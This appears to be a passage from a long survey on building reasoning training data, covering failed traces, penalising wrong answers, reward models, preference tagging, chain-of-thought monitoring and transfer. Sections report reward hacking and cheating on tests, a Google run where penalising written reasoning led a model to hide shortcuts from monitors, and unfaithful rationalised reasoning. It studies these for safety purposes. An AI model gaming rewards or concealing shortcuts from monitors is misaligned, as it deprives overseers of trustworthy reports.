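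The effect of a failed trace depended heavily on its quality. Showing the student a strong model's failed trace made it more likely to solve the problem, while the student's own failed traces helped little. The student did worse than with no trace at all when it saw a weaker model's failed trace, a strong model's trace with its contents shuffled, or only the strong model's wrong answer. According to an automatic step checker, the strong model's traces stayed sound for longer before going wrong.

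Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks with the method, compared with 37.0 per cent under GRPO. The average on three other benchmarks rose from 20.9 to 40.0 per cent, but most of that gain came from ARC, a set of school science questions. The GRPO model scored 22.5 per cent on ARC, below the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to give its answers in the required form. Ordinary GRPO also did not use a stronger model, and some of the gain may come from the good steps in the expert's failed attempts.

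### Punishing wrong answers

Reinforcement learning normally encourages right attempts and discourages wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested how often it found a right answer in one try and in 256 tries:

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
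|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Reward right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalise wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right attempts at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalties alone gave almost the full improvement on a single try without narrowing the range of solutions that the model could find. Rewards alone narrowed it. (AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points over 256 tries is one problem.)

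The penalty moves probability from the tokens in a wrong attempt to other tokens. If the model gives probability π_y to a token y in that attempt, the penalty lowers y's score before normalisation in proportion to π_y(1 − π_y) and raises the score of every other token v in proportion to π_yπ_v. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an attempt with the first one fails. Their scores then change in proportion to −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. The penalty contains no information about which alternative is right, so the method depends on the model already giving good alternatives more probability than bad ones.

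An outcome label penalises the sound steps of a wrong attempt along with the mistake, but this does limited damage to steps the model gives a high probability. The push on a token with a probability of 0.99 is only about 0.01. A fixed collection of another model's mistakes would also have little effect under this loss, because if the student gives a mistaken token a probability of 0.001, the push is only about 0.001. Zhu and colleagues used the student's own new attempts throughout. They experimented only on Qwen models, which already reason well, and found that performance fell noticeably if penalties alone continued for hundreds of training steps.

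### Plausible mistakes

DPO can use stored mistakes, but they have to be good ones. In February 2026, Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, plus bonuses if other models rated its reasoning highly. A right answer earned only a small reward, and bad formatting earned −1. The researchers paired the results with right solutions and used them for DPO on students that had already been through reinforcement learning. Averages over seven benchmarks, in per cent:

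| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Imitating wrong-answer traces | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO with plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

These averages are recalculated from the individual scores because the paper divides the sum of seven scores by eight. For example, the paper lists Qwen2.5-7B's average as 39.43 before DPO and 39.89 after DPO with plausible mistakes.

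Plausible mistakes did better than ordinary ones with all three students, but the gain over doing nothing was at most 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-7B improved on four benchmarks and got worse on three. Another model classified most of the plausible mistakes as knowledge errors, such as a false theorem in an otherwise tidy argument, and most of the ordinary ones as logical errors. The students may therefore have learned more about spotting false facts than bad inferences.

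The second row of the table also shows a limit to Tian and colleagues' finding. When the students had already been through reinforcement learning, imitating wrong-answer traces lowered the average score of all three. This is probably because a base model can learn a lot from any orderly solution, whereas a trained reasoner may already do better than the traces it has to copy.

### Sorting the rejected traces

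A builder with a pile of rejected traces should therefore first find out why the checker rejected them. In Tian and colleagues' mathematics set, this would mean rechecking 2,599 traces before treating any of them as examples of bad reasoning. The rest can go in different directions:

| Treatment | Which traces | How to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Sound method with one small slip | Imitate unmarked if right traces are scarce and the student is still weak |
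| Correct | A clear mistake that someone can locate | Add the correction straight after the mistake, or have the student write it |
| Mark | A believable fallacy that runs through the argument | Label it as flawed, or pair it with a sound argument on the same question |
| Drop | Invented formulas, muddle, or checks that check nothing | Leave out of anything the model imitates |

Chandra and colleagues' experiment supports dropping nonsense, and Ye and colleagues' supports including corrections, at least in pretraining. The evidence for marking flawed traces is weaker. It comes mainly from tagging web pages, since neither Yu and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues trained students on marked traces. It would be easy to add a marked version to either experiment.

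Changing the question can sometimes repair a misreading. If the graph in the driving problem showed 40 miles per square, 64 miles an hour would be correct and the whole trace would be sound. Changing the graph takes one edit instead of rewriting every line after the mistake.

Traces that reach the right answer need checking too. In Chandra and colleagues' small sample from Gemma, about four in ten of these traces used bad reasoning. If the rate is similar elsewhere, a builder who keeps every trace with a correct answer will train the model on many unsound arguments. A step verifier could find some of them, though it will also make mistakes. Everyday arguments usually have no answer to check, so a builder has to judge the reasoning from the start.

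## How this differs from reward modelling for alignment

AI companies already collect human judgements of model outputs on a large scale, mostly for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people want. They train a reward model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, then train the main model to write outputs that score well. A dataset of good and bad reasoning can use many of the same raters and tools, but its raters judge how good the reasoning is instead of which output they prefer. People sometimes prefer the output with worse reasoning, so a builder who confuses the two judgements will reward bad reasoning in those cases.

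### Learning a score from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the method to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

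With a language model, the procedure goes like this:

1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and training adjusts the scores to predict people's choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the main model to write answers with higher scores.
5. People compare some of the new answers, and the cycle repeats.

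The scores predict choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 point more than B, people should prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 3 points raises this to 95 per cent. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. With a lead of 1 point, it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of about 174 points gives the same 73 per cent. Direct preference optimisation, which can train a model on pairs of good and flawed traces, uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

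People sometimes choose wrongly even when the better answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, so the predicted probability of either choice never exceeds 95 per cent. They also found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the model from exploiting weaknesses in the learned scores.

A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons uses only the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one will be preferred. Adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scores rank answers but no fixed score separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. If two answers contain the same fallacy, one is still ranked above the other, whereas a reasoning-quality label can mark both as unsound.

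In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. The contractors preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues point out that this aligns a model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

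Training on preferences also made the answers more accurate. When answers should contain only information from the prompt, the trained models made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But they could still fail to notice a false premise in a user's instructions. Their scores also fell on some standard tests, including DROP, the test of combining facts from a passage. Mixing pretraining text back into the training recovered much of the loss.

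### A good argument for a burglary

Suppose a user asks for the best time to burgle a neighbour's house. The model replies that the neighbour's car is gone from nine to six on weekdays and that a cleaner comes every weekday except Tuesday, so the house is most likely to be empty on Tuesday. The conclusion follows, and the reasoning is good if the facts are right, but almost nobody would want a model to give that answer.

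Suppose a councillor asks a model whether the town's new speed cameras are working. The model's answer congratulates the councillor and credits the cameras with preventing 80 crashes, because crashes on the roads with cameras fell from 240 to 160. A councillor hoping for good news may prefer this to a careful answer about luck and missing comparisons, but the reasoning is bad because it ignores both.

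| | Reasoning-quality label | Preference label |
|---|---|---|
| What raters judge | How well the argument supports its conclusion | Whether the model behaved as they want |
| Standard | Validity and truth | The approval of the chosen raters |
| Usual role in training | Information about a text, used to select or tag it | A score for the model to maximise |
| Typical failure | Rewarding a scholarly style, or good arguments for bad aims | Flattery, or answers that exploit the reward model |
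| Burglary answer | Good | Bad |
| Camera answer | Bad | Possibly good |

The standards overlap in practice. Ouyang and colleagues wanted answers to be honest as well as helpful and harmless, so a careful preference rater would mark down the camera answer too. Outside logic and mathematics, soundness labels also depend on opinion, as in LMCA, the collection of rated philosophical arguments. The main difference is the question raters answer. A single overall score would combine soundness and preference, and a low score for the burglary answer could teach a model that the answer's inference was faulty. A builder can avoid this by collecting and storing the two judgements separately.

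### How far a wrong label can push a model

Tags and rewards respond differently to a judge's mistakes. If a model has learned tagged text perfectly, asking it for "good" text gives each text x the probability

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}\,p(x)$$

Because p(good | x) can't exceed 1, asking the model for good text can make no text more than 1/p(good) times as likely. If the judge labels 20 per cent of texts good, the limit is five times. Suppose the judge always approves of a certain meaningless answer, which the model would normally write once in a million attempts. Asking for good text raises that rate to at most five in a million.

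Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Each time the meaningless answer earns a high reward, training makes it more likely, and it can eventually become the model's usual answer. Roughly this happened in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where a model learned to produce nonsense that a trained answer checker marked as correct. Developers can limit how far the model moves from its starting point, but that also limits how much it can improve.

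Reward hacking means getting a reward without doing the task, and it can also happen when the reward isn't based on preferences. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models trained for capability learned exploits that also worked on new tasks. Among recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of tests by the security startup Gray Swan and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Gray Swan argues that even a low rate adds up, because agents have many chances to cheat every day.

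### Tagging text with preferences

Preference labels can also work as tags. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, using labels for three kinds of unwanted text: offensive language, personal information and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Existing programs, rather than people, scored each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it.

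If cᵢ is the tag on segment xᵢ, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(c_i, x_i \mid c_1, x_1, \dots, c_{i-1}, x_{i-1})$$

This loss includes the tags, so the model also learns to predict whether the next sentence will be good. When the researchers used the model, they prompted it with the "good" tag.

Tagging offered a better overall balance than filtering, penalising the words in bad sentences, or either of two ways of giving good sentences more weight, although filtering produced cleaner code. Tagging cut the average offensiveness score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and on general language tests it did about as well as ordinary training. The program that assigned the tags also scored the output, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning that program's quirks.

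Tagging from the start of pretraining also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on tagged text, even when the fine-tuning used 1.6 billion tokens. But a builder may not have to tag all the data. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) mentions later work that got good results on offensive language by tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data.

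Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to label the good and bad parts of an argument. However, judging a step in an argument takes more context than recognising an insult, which a program can often do from one sentence. Whether "the cameras therefore prevented 80 crashes" is sound depends on what came before, so the judge would need to read the whole argument to tag it correctly.

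### Judges that serve both purposes

Both fields also use step labels. Lightman and colleagues reported more right answers with them, and also argued that rewarding steps people endorse is safer than rewarding only the outcome. MIRI mentioned alignment proposals that would train an AI's thoughts to match those of real people. Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's announcement of the Visible Thoughts Project, had little hope for such plans but wanted evidence on whether models could think in readable steps.

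A trained judge of arguments is just as flexible. It could choose essays for a pretraining corpus, reward a model for writing better ones, or look for holes in a model's argument that a new system is safe to release. But using the same judge for training and for safety checks is risky, because a model trained to satisfy the judge may have learned which mistakes it misses, and the safety check would miss them too. A judge kept out of training would give more independent evidence.

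### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

Developers can read a model's reasoning trace for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that this can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs, and that GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model, o3-mini. Developers may also want to penalise the model whenever its trace mentions a shortcut.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A program gives a reward of 1 for code that passes its tests. Honest work passes 40 per cent of the time, a shortcut always passes, and a monitor subtracts 0.5 if the trace mentions the shortcut. The average rewards are:

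| Behaviour | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, a model earns more by taking the shortcut silently than by taking it openly, but honest work still isn't the best choice. Doubling the penalty would not help, since the silent shortcut would still earn 1. The developer has to fix the tests so that the shortcut fails.

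Google described a similar case in October 2026. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any released model. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

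If the signs of hacking rose in line with the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned, though the evidence comes from one small run.

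According to a passage of the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google uses its monitors' findings to fix flaws in training tasks but avoids using them as a training signal, so that reasoning traces remain useful for monitoring. Such rules are easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed its reasoning to the training signal, and that this was at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

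The amount of pressure seems to matter. *CoT Monitoring* found that a little pressure made agents more capable and better aligned, but with too much, they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. thezvi thinks the pressure developers have applied so far has probably been too weak to do much damage.

Labels for sound reasoning could cause the same problem if they are used as penalties. A false step in a proof is hard to hide because removing it leaves a gap, but a model can easily leave out a remark such as "I'll guess the answer and work backwards." A builder could reduce the risk by judging only the finished argument, not the working notes.

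Filtering the notes can also leave behind the traces that don't mention their shortcuts. Suppose a builder has 100 traces that contain shortcuts, 89 of which mention them, and uses a monitor to find and remove those 89. A model that imitates the remaining 11 will learn to take shortcuts without saying so. To catch those 11, the builder has to inspect the solutions as well as the notes.

### Does better reasoning data make AI safer?

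Most people who build reasoning data want models that reason better, but two groups have given safety as their main reason. MIRI wanted to make a model's thinking visible, and Cooper and colleagues want AI systems to help with research on AI risks. Much of that research depends on the kind of argument collected in LMCA.

The hope that visible reasoning will help with safety depends on being able to trust what a model writes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity" for safety. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) says it helps both problem-solving and safety research, but warns in its title that a trace can mislead.

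A model may give a sound-looking argument that isn't the reason for its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes models that were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes they answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time, apparently because they leaned towards saying yes. This rationalisation occurred in up to 13 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on. A judge who rates one argument at a time could approve both. Better reasoning data may teach a model to write clearer arguments without making them a more accurate record of how it reached its answers.

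Cooper and colleagues argue that AI may eventually do far more work on reducing AI risks than people do unaided. They think a lot depends on how early AI can do this work compared with when it gains dangerous abilities. They suggest selectively improving the skills the work requires, including reasoning about how to govern and align AI.

Suppose that, at the current pace, adequate safety methods are six years away and a dangerous capability is five years away. If new training data makes safety research 50% faster and other progress 10% faster, the methods arrive after four years and the capability after about four and a half. If the data makes both 50% faster, the methods still take four years, but the capability arrives after three years and four months, so society is still unprepared for it and faces it sooner than it would have without the data.

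General reasoning is an awkward goal for a safety project, because the better the training data transfers across fields, the more it also helps people who are building more powerful systems. In Cooper and colleagues' earlier comparison of thinking modes, special training that was probably centred on mathematics and code did little for philosophical argument, which offers some hope that the skills can be separated. If the reverse also holds, philosophical training data might improve safety research without speeding up engineering much. That would not answer williawa, who opposes making models better at philosophical reasoning at all.

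The worry about reasoning data is that the method might make models more capable whether or not they are aligned. *Aligning language models with human preferences* cites the success of tagging to suggest that alignment and capability need not conflict on many practical tasks. That finding doesn't resolve the worry, because it is about whether aligning a model makes it less capable.

Builders can consider the risk of advancing capabilities when they decide what to publish. MIRI's policy was to try a project privately first if it might advance capabilities, and to make it public only if the expected benefits for alignment outweighed that risk. It made the Visible Thoughts Project public partly because others had published related results and the likely gain in capability seemed modest.

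## Choosing the training stage and testing whether the gain is general

Once a dataset is finished, its developers have to decide at which stage to train the model on it, then test whether the model has learned to reason or only learned to solve the kind of problem in the data. Experiments since 2025 suggest that large, varied datasets help most in pretraining, while small, carefully made ones help most in fine-tuning. There is much less evidence that the gains extend to fields the data doesn't cover.

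### Reasoning data early or late

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained four models from scratch, each with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. One saw no reasoning data. For the other three, questions with worked answers made up a fifth of the text. These came from a large collection (336 billion tokens of uneven quality), a small one (1.2 million examples, with long reasoning traces by strong models), or both. Average scores in per cent:

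| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on the small collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small collection | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so the lower scores don't mean that it did damage.

The researchers then trained the first and last models with reinforcement learning. The model with both collections averaged 56.7 per cent and the one without reasoning data averaged 37.9, a difference the paper's abstract reports as a "19% average gain". It is safer to say that the advantage lasted than to say, as the paper does, that it widened at every stage, because the two models were already 21 points apart before reinforcement learning, on a slightly different set of tests.

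Doubling the fine-tuning of the model pretrained without reasoning data raised its score to 34.0, still below the weakest of the models pretrained with it. However, those models had been pretrained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, far more than the extra fine-tuning added. The extra fine-tuning also probably repeated earlier samples, since the standard recipe already used 4.8 million samples and the small collection has only 1.2 million. More varied fine-tuning data might have done better.

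Akter and colleagues conclude that pretraining benefits most from diversity and fine-tuning from quality. In pretraining, the large collection beat the small one by 9.1 points. In fine-tuning, the small collection did better, averaging 45.0 per cent against 31.5 for the large one across the three models that had already been trained on reasoning data.

Both comparisons vary several things at once. If the small collection's examples average 10,000 tokens, a model would have to read the collection about 17 times to fill a fifth of its pretraining, so repetition may explain the worse result. The difference in "quality" is also partly a difference in length. When Akter and colleagues kept only the answers of more than 4,096 tokens from the large collection, one model's score after fine-tuning rose from 32.8 to 42.7, which is about 10 of the 14 points separating the two collections for that model.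 Nobody labelled whether the reasoning steps were sound. On a test of following instructions, the small collection led to a lower score than the large one, 43.6 per cent compared with 54.6.

The gain from early reasoning data was also far from general. More than half of the large collection was mathematics, and it raised mathematics scores after pretraining by 28 points. But the average on four tests of common sense and reading rose from 75.6 to at most 76.8.

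### What later training can build on

Chess offers a cheaper way to study how the stages fit together, because a program can check every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games. They then fine-tuned the models on traces that list possible continuations, and used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Their results roughly fit the formula

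$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

R is the share of puzzles solved after using computing power C for reinforcement learning. L is the loss after pretraining, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The first term is the score at a reference amount of computing power, C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase. Models with a lower loss had a higher first term, and models pretrained on more tokens had a larger g. For example, if one model scores 40 per cent at C_ref and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while a better-pretrained one scores 50 per cent and gains 8, ten times the computing power widens the gap from 10 points to 13.

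A 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical web pages showed the same pattern. Both studies find that later training builds on what pretraining supplied and has trouble making up for a weak start. But Shen and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining, not its content, and their chess games contained no written reasoning, so a builder can't tell from their result whether a billion tokens of annotated arguments would help more than a billion tokens of ordinary text.

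Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a batch of 16 attempts contains at least one right answer only 1.6 per cent of the time. In the other batches, every attempt earns the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. If earlier data raises the success rate to 5 per cent, 56 per cent of batches contain at least one right answer.

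Pretraining shouldn't use all the computing power, though. For one small chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total computing power grew. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes led the model to play correct moves it had almost never played before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

### A thousand good examples

Two collections from 2025, LIMO and s1, show that fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of examples can produce strong reasoning, which seems to contradict all this. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a survey of more than 150 studies and system reports, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reconcile the findings by arguing that so few examples work only when the base model already has the skill.

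The small amount of fine-tuning data supports that view. A thousand traces of 10,000 tokens come to 10 million tokens, a millionth of a pretraining run of 10 trillion. A model is unlikely to learn contest mathematics from so little, but it could easily learn to work at length, check itself and use what it knows. In Akter and colleagues' experiment, models with different pretraining were 21 points apart after fine-tuning on the same examples. Yu and colleagues' student models learned nearly as much from wrong answers as from right ones, which also supports this view.

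A builder can test this before fine-tuning by having the base model attempt each test problem a few hundred times. If the base model sometimes succeeds, the examples may only be making an existing skill more reliable. If it never succeeds and the fine-tuned model often does, the examples probably taught a new skill. A small set that works well on one model may do little for another, so the builder should try it on several.

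The size of a dataset therefore largely determines which training stage it can be used in. Handmade records such as MIRI's annotated stories belong in fine-tuning, or in testing the models that label other data. Generated arguments and machine-labelled web pages are plentiful enough for pretraining.

### Does mathematics carry over?

Most reasoning data is mathematical, so developers need to know whether training on mathematics helps with other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that many had improved at mathematics but not at other tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains to other tasks better than models trained by fine-tuning.

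Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers trained two copies of the Qwen3-14B base model on the same mathematics problems. One imitated traces by a larger Qwen model that had reached the right answer. The other used reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers. Scores in per cent:

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
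| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Detecting hallucinations (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies did about equally well at contest mathematics, but the fine-tuned copy got much worse at other tasks. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning also changed the model's token probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did, even on text unrelated to mathematics. This makes sense because fine-tuning pushes a model towards another model's wording, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. The words that reinforcement learning shifted most included "but" and "so".

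Some of these scores reflect the form of the answers more than reasoning. Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model had nearly the same starting scores in mathematics, science and programming, but it scored 54.3 per cent on ACPBench, not 10.7. Most of the gain in planning therefore probably came from the model learning to answer in the expected form. The average of the three other reasoning tests goes from 36.6 to 37.5 with fine-tuning and to 46.2 with reinforcement learning. The 2.3 per cent on HaluEval also looks like a failure to give a readable answer.

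ACPBench also distorts the paper's measure of transfer, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. The rise on ACPBench from 10.7 to 68.6 counts as a gain of 541 per cent, which lifts the average and hides the losses in programming and medicine.

The advantage of reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed either. When Cheng and colleagues used it on mathematics alone, their Gemma model got worse at science and planning. Transfer from generated puzzles and wrong-answer traces also varied between models. Adding ordinary conversations and instructions to a mathematics fine-tuning set might prevent much of the damage, but Huan and colleagues didn't try it.

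### Judging a dataset before training on it

Training a model to find out whether a dataset is good is expensive. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements that would predict the result. They had a model rewrite the reasoning in 22,571 Polish examples in three ways: as a short summary, in vague and childish language, and at much greater length. The questions and final answers stayed the same. They then fine-tuned two Polish models on each version.

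The best version depended on the model. The long version raised the larger model's score on new Polish reasoning problems from 62.4 to 70.1 per cent. It slightly lowered the smaller model's score on those problems and cut the smaller model's average over all the tests from 49.4 to 34.9. A judge had rated 95 per cent of the steps in the long version valid, more than in any other version, so valid steps didn't guarantee a good result. Length may be one reason, because the long examples averaged more than 10,000 tokens and the training runs used at most 8,192, so the software presumably cut many of them short.

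Langner and colleagues report strong correlations between their measurements and the models' gains, including six perfect ones, but each correlation rests on only four datasets. Two random rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching, so with nine measurements, two models and six benchmarks, we would expect about four perfect correlations by luck. The measurements may be useful, but showing that would take dozens of datasets.

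Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, choose individual examples instead of rating whole datasets:

1. They add random noise to a model's parameters and measure its loss on the first 100 tokens of each trace. These tokens usually restate the problem, and the loss tends to be higher for hard problems.
2. They drop the easy problems.
3. They use the loss on the first 1,000 tokens, measured on several altered copies of the model, to group similar examples, and take some from each group.

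After fine-tuning on 1,000 medical examples chosen this way, a Qwen model averaged 57.7 per cent on ten medical tests, compared with 54.1 when the researchers removed every part of the selection method. The method also beat the best rival method by up to 1.7 points while reading far fewer tokens. It still requires some training, because step 3 needs a copy of the model already fine-tuned on similar data. The method also selects for difficulty and variety, and the makers of both datasets had already removed traces with wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that the first 100 tokens can reveal a fallacy.

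### What dataset papers leave out

Even after training, a higher score may be hard to explain. Li and colleagues list common mistakes in how researchers describe their data, and the details that would prevent them:

- Calling problems "hard" without naming the model. A problem can be impossible for one model, useful for another and trivial for a third, so the report should give the model's success rate and how many attempts it made.
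- Giving the number of examples but not their sources, the filters, the model that wrote the traces, or any check for leaked test questions.
- Treating long traces as good reasoning, without checking the steps.
- Publishing only an agent's clean successes, which removes the failed actions and retries that show how it recovered.
- Crediting a new training algorithm when the problems, traces or verifier changed too.
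- Reporting a higher score without saying how much computing power the model used during the test.

The survey also cites evidence that scores can shift with the random seed, and that models with web search sometimes find benchmark answers online. It didn't rerun the experiments, so it doesn't show how many published gains would disappear with better reporting.

### A controlled test

Many of these problems go away if the builder compares copies of one model that differ only in their labels. A builder can extend the earlier test on pairs of sound and flawed arguments to a whole labelled corpus:

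1. Make several copies of one pretrained model, and train them on the same documents for the same number of steps.
2. Give one copy the true labels. Give another the same labels shuffled among all the documents, and a third the labels shuffled only within each website. A fourth gets one fixed mark in place of every label, so that the number of tokens stays the same.
3. Train a fifth copy on ordinary web text, with equal computing power.
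4. Keep at least two fields, such as law and medicine, and one type of task, such as planning, out of the labelled data.
5. Search the data for test questions, including paraphrases, and write some new questions after the dataset is final.
6. Test every copy, with and without a request for sound reasoning. Then put them all through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and test them again.
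7. Repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds.

Shuffling the labels within each website separates what a label might convey about the website from what it might convey about the particular argument. If 90 per cent of a medical journal's arguments are labelled sound and 30 per cent of a forum's are, shuffling leaves those shares unchanged, but the labels no longer show which arguments are sound.

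A few test questions leaked into the training data can raise the score enough to look like a real improvement. If 5 per cent of the test questions are in the data, and the model gets all of those right instead of 60 per cent, its score rises by two points. The leak should affect the first four copies about equally, since their training data contains the same documents, so it mainly distorts the comparison with the fifth.

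Random variation between runs matters as much. If repeated runs of the same recipe typically differ from their average by one point, the difference between two recipes has a standard error of 1.4 points with one run each. With four runs each, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, small enough to detect a true difference of two points more often than not.

The likely patterns and their most natural explanations are:

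| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| True labels win, including in the fields and tasks left out | The labels improved general reasoning |
| True labels win only in the fields included | The model learned what good work looks like in those fields |
| True labels tie with labels shuffled within websites, and both beat the full shuffle | The labels mostly identify good sources |
| The first four copies tie, and all beat the one trained on web text | The documents helped, but the labels added nothing |
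| The first four copies beat the fifth on old questions but not on new ones | Test questions leaked |
| True labels win only when the prompt asks for sound reasoning | The model needs the label to use what it learned |
| The lead disappears after reinforcement learning | The labels gave a head start that later training supplies anyway |

A tie between all five copies would be the hardest result to interpret, because the labels might be useless, the dataset might be too small, or the model might be too weak to learn from it. Before giving up, the builder could repeat the test with a larger model or check whether the first copy can tell sound arguments from unsound ones in the fields it was trained on.

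### Work that no program can check

The held-out tests should include open-ended work, because a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short in practice. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write that benchmarks make models look better than this partly because most benchmark tasks are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

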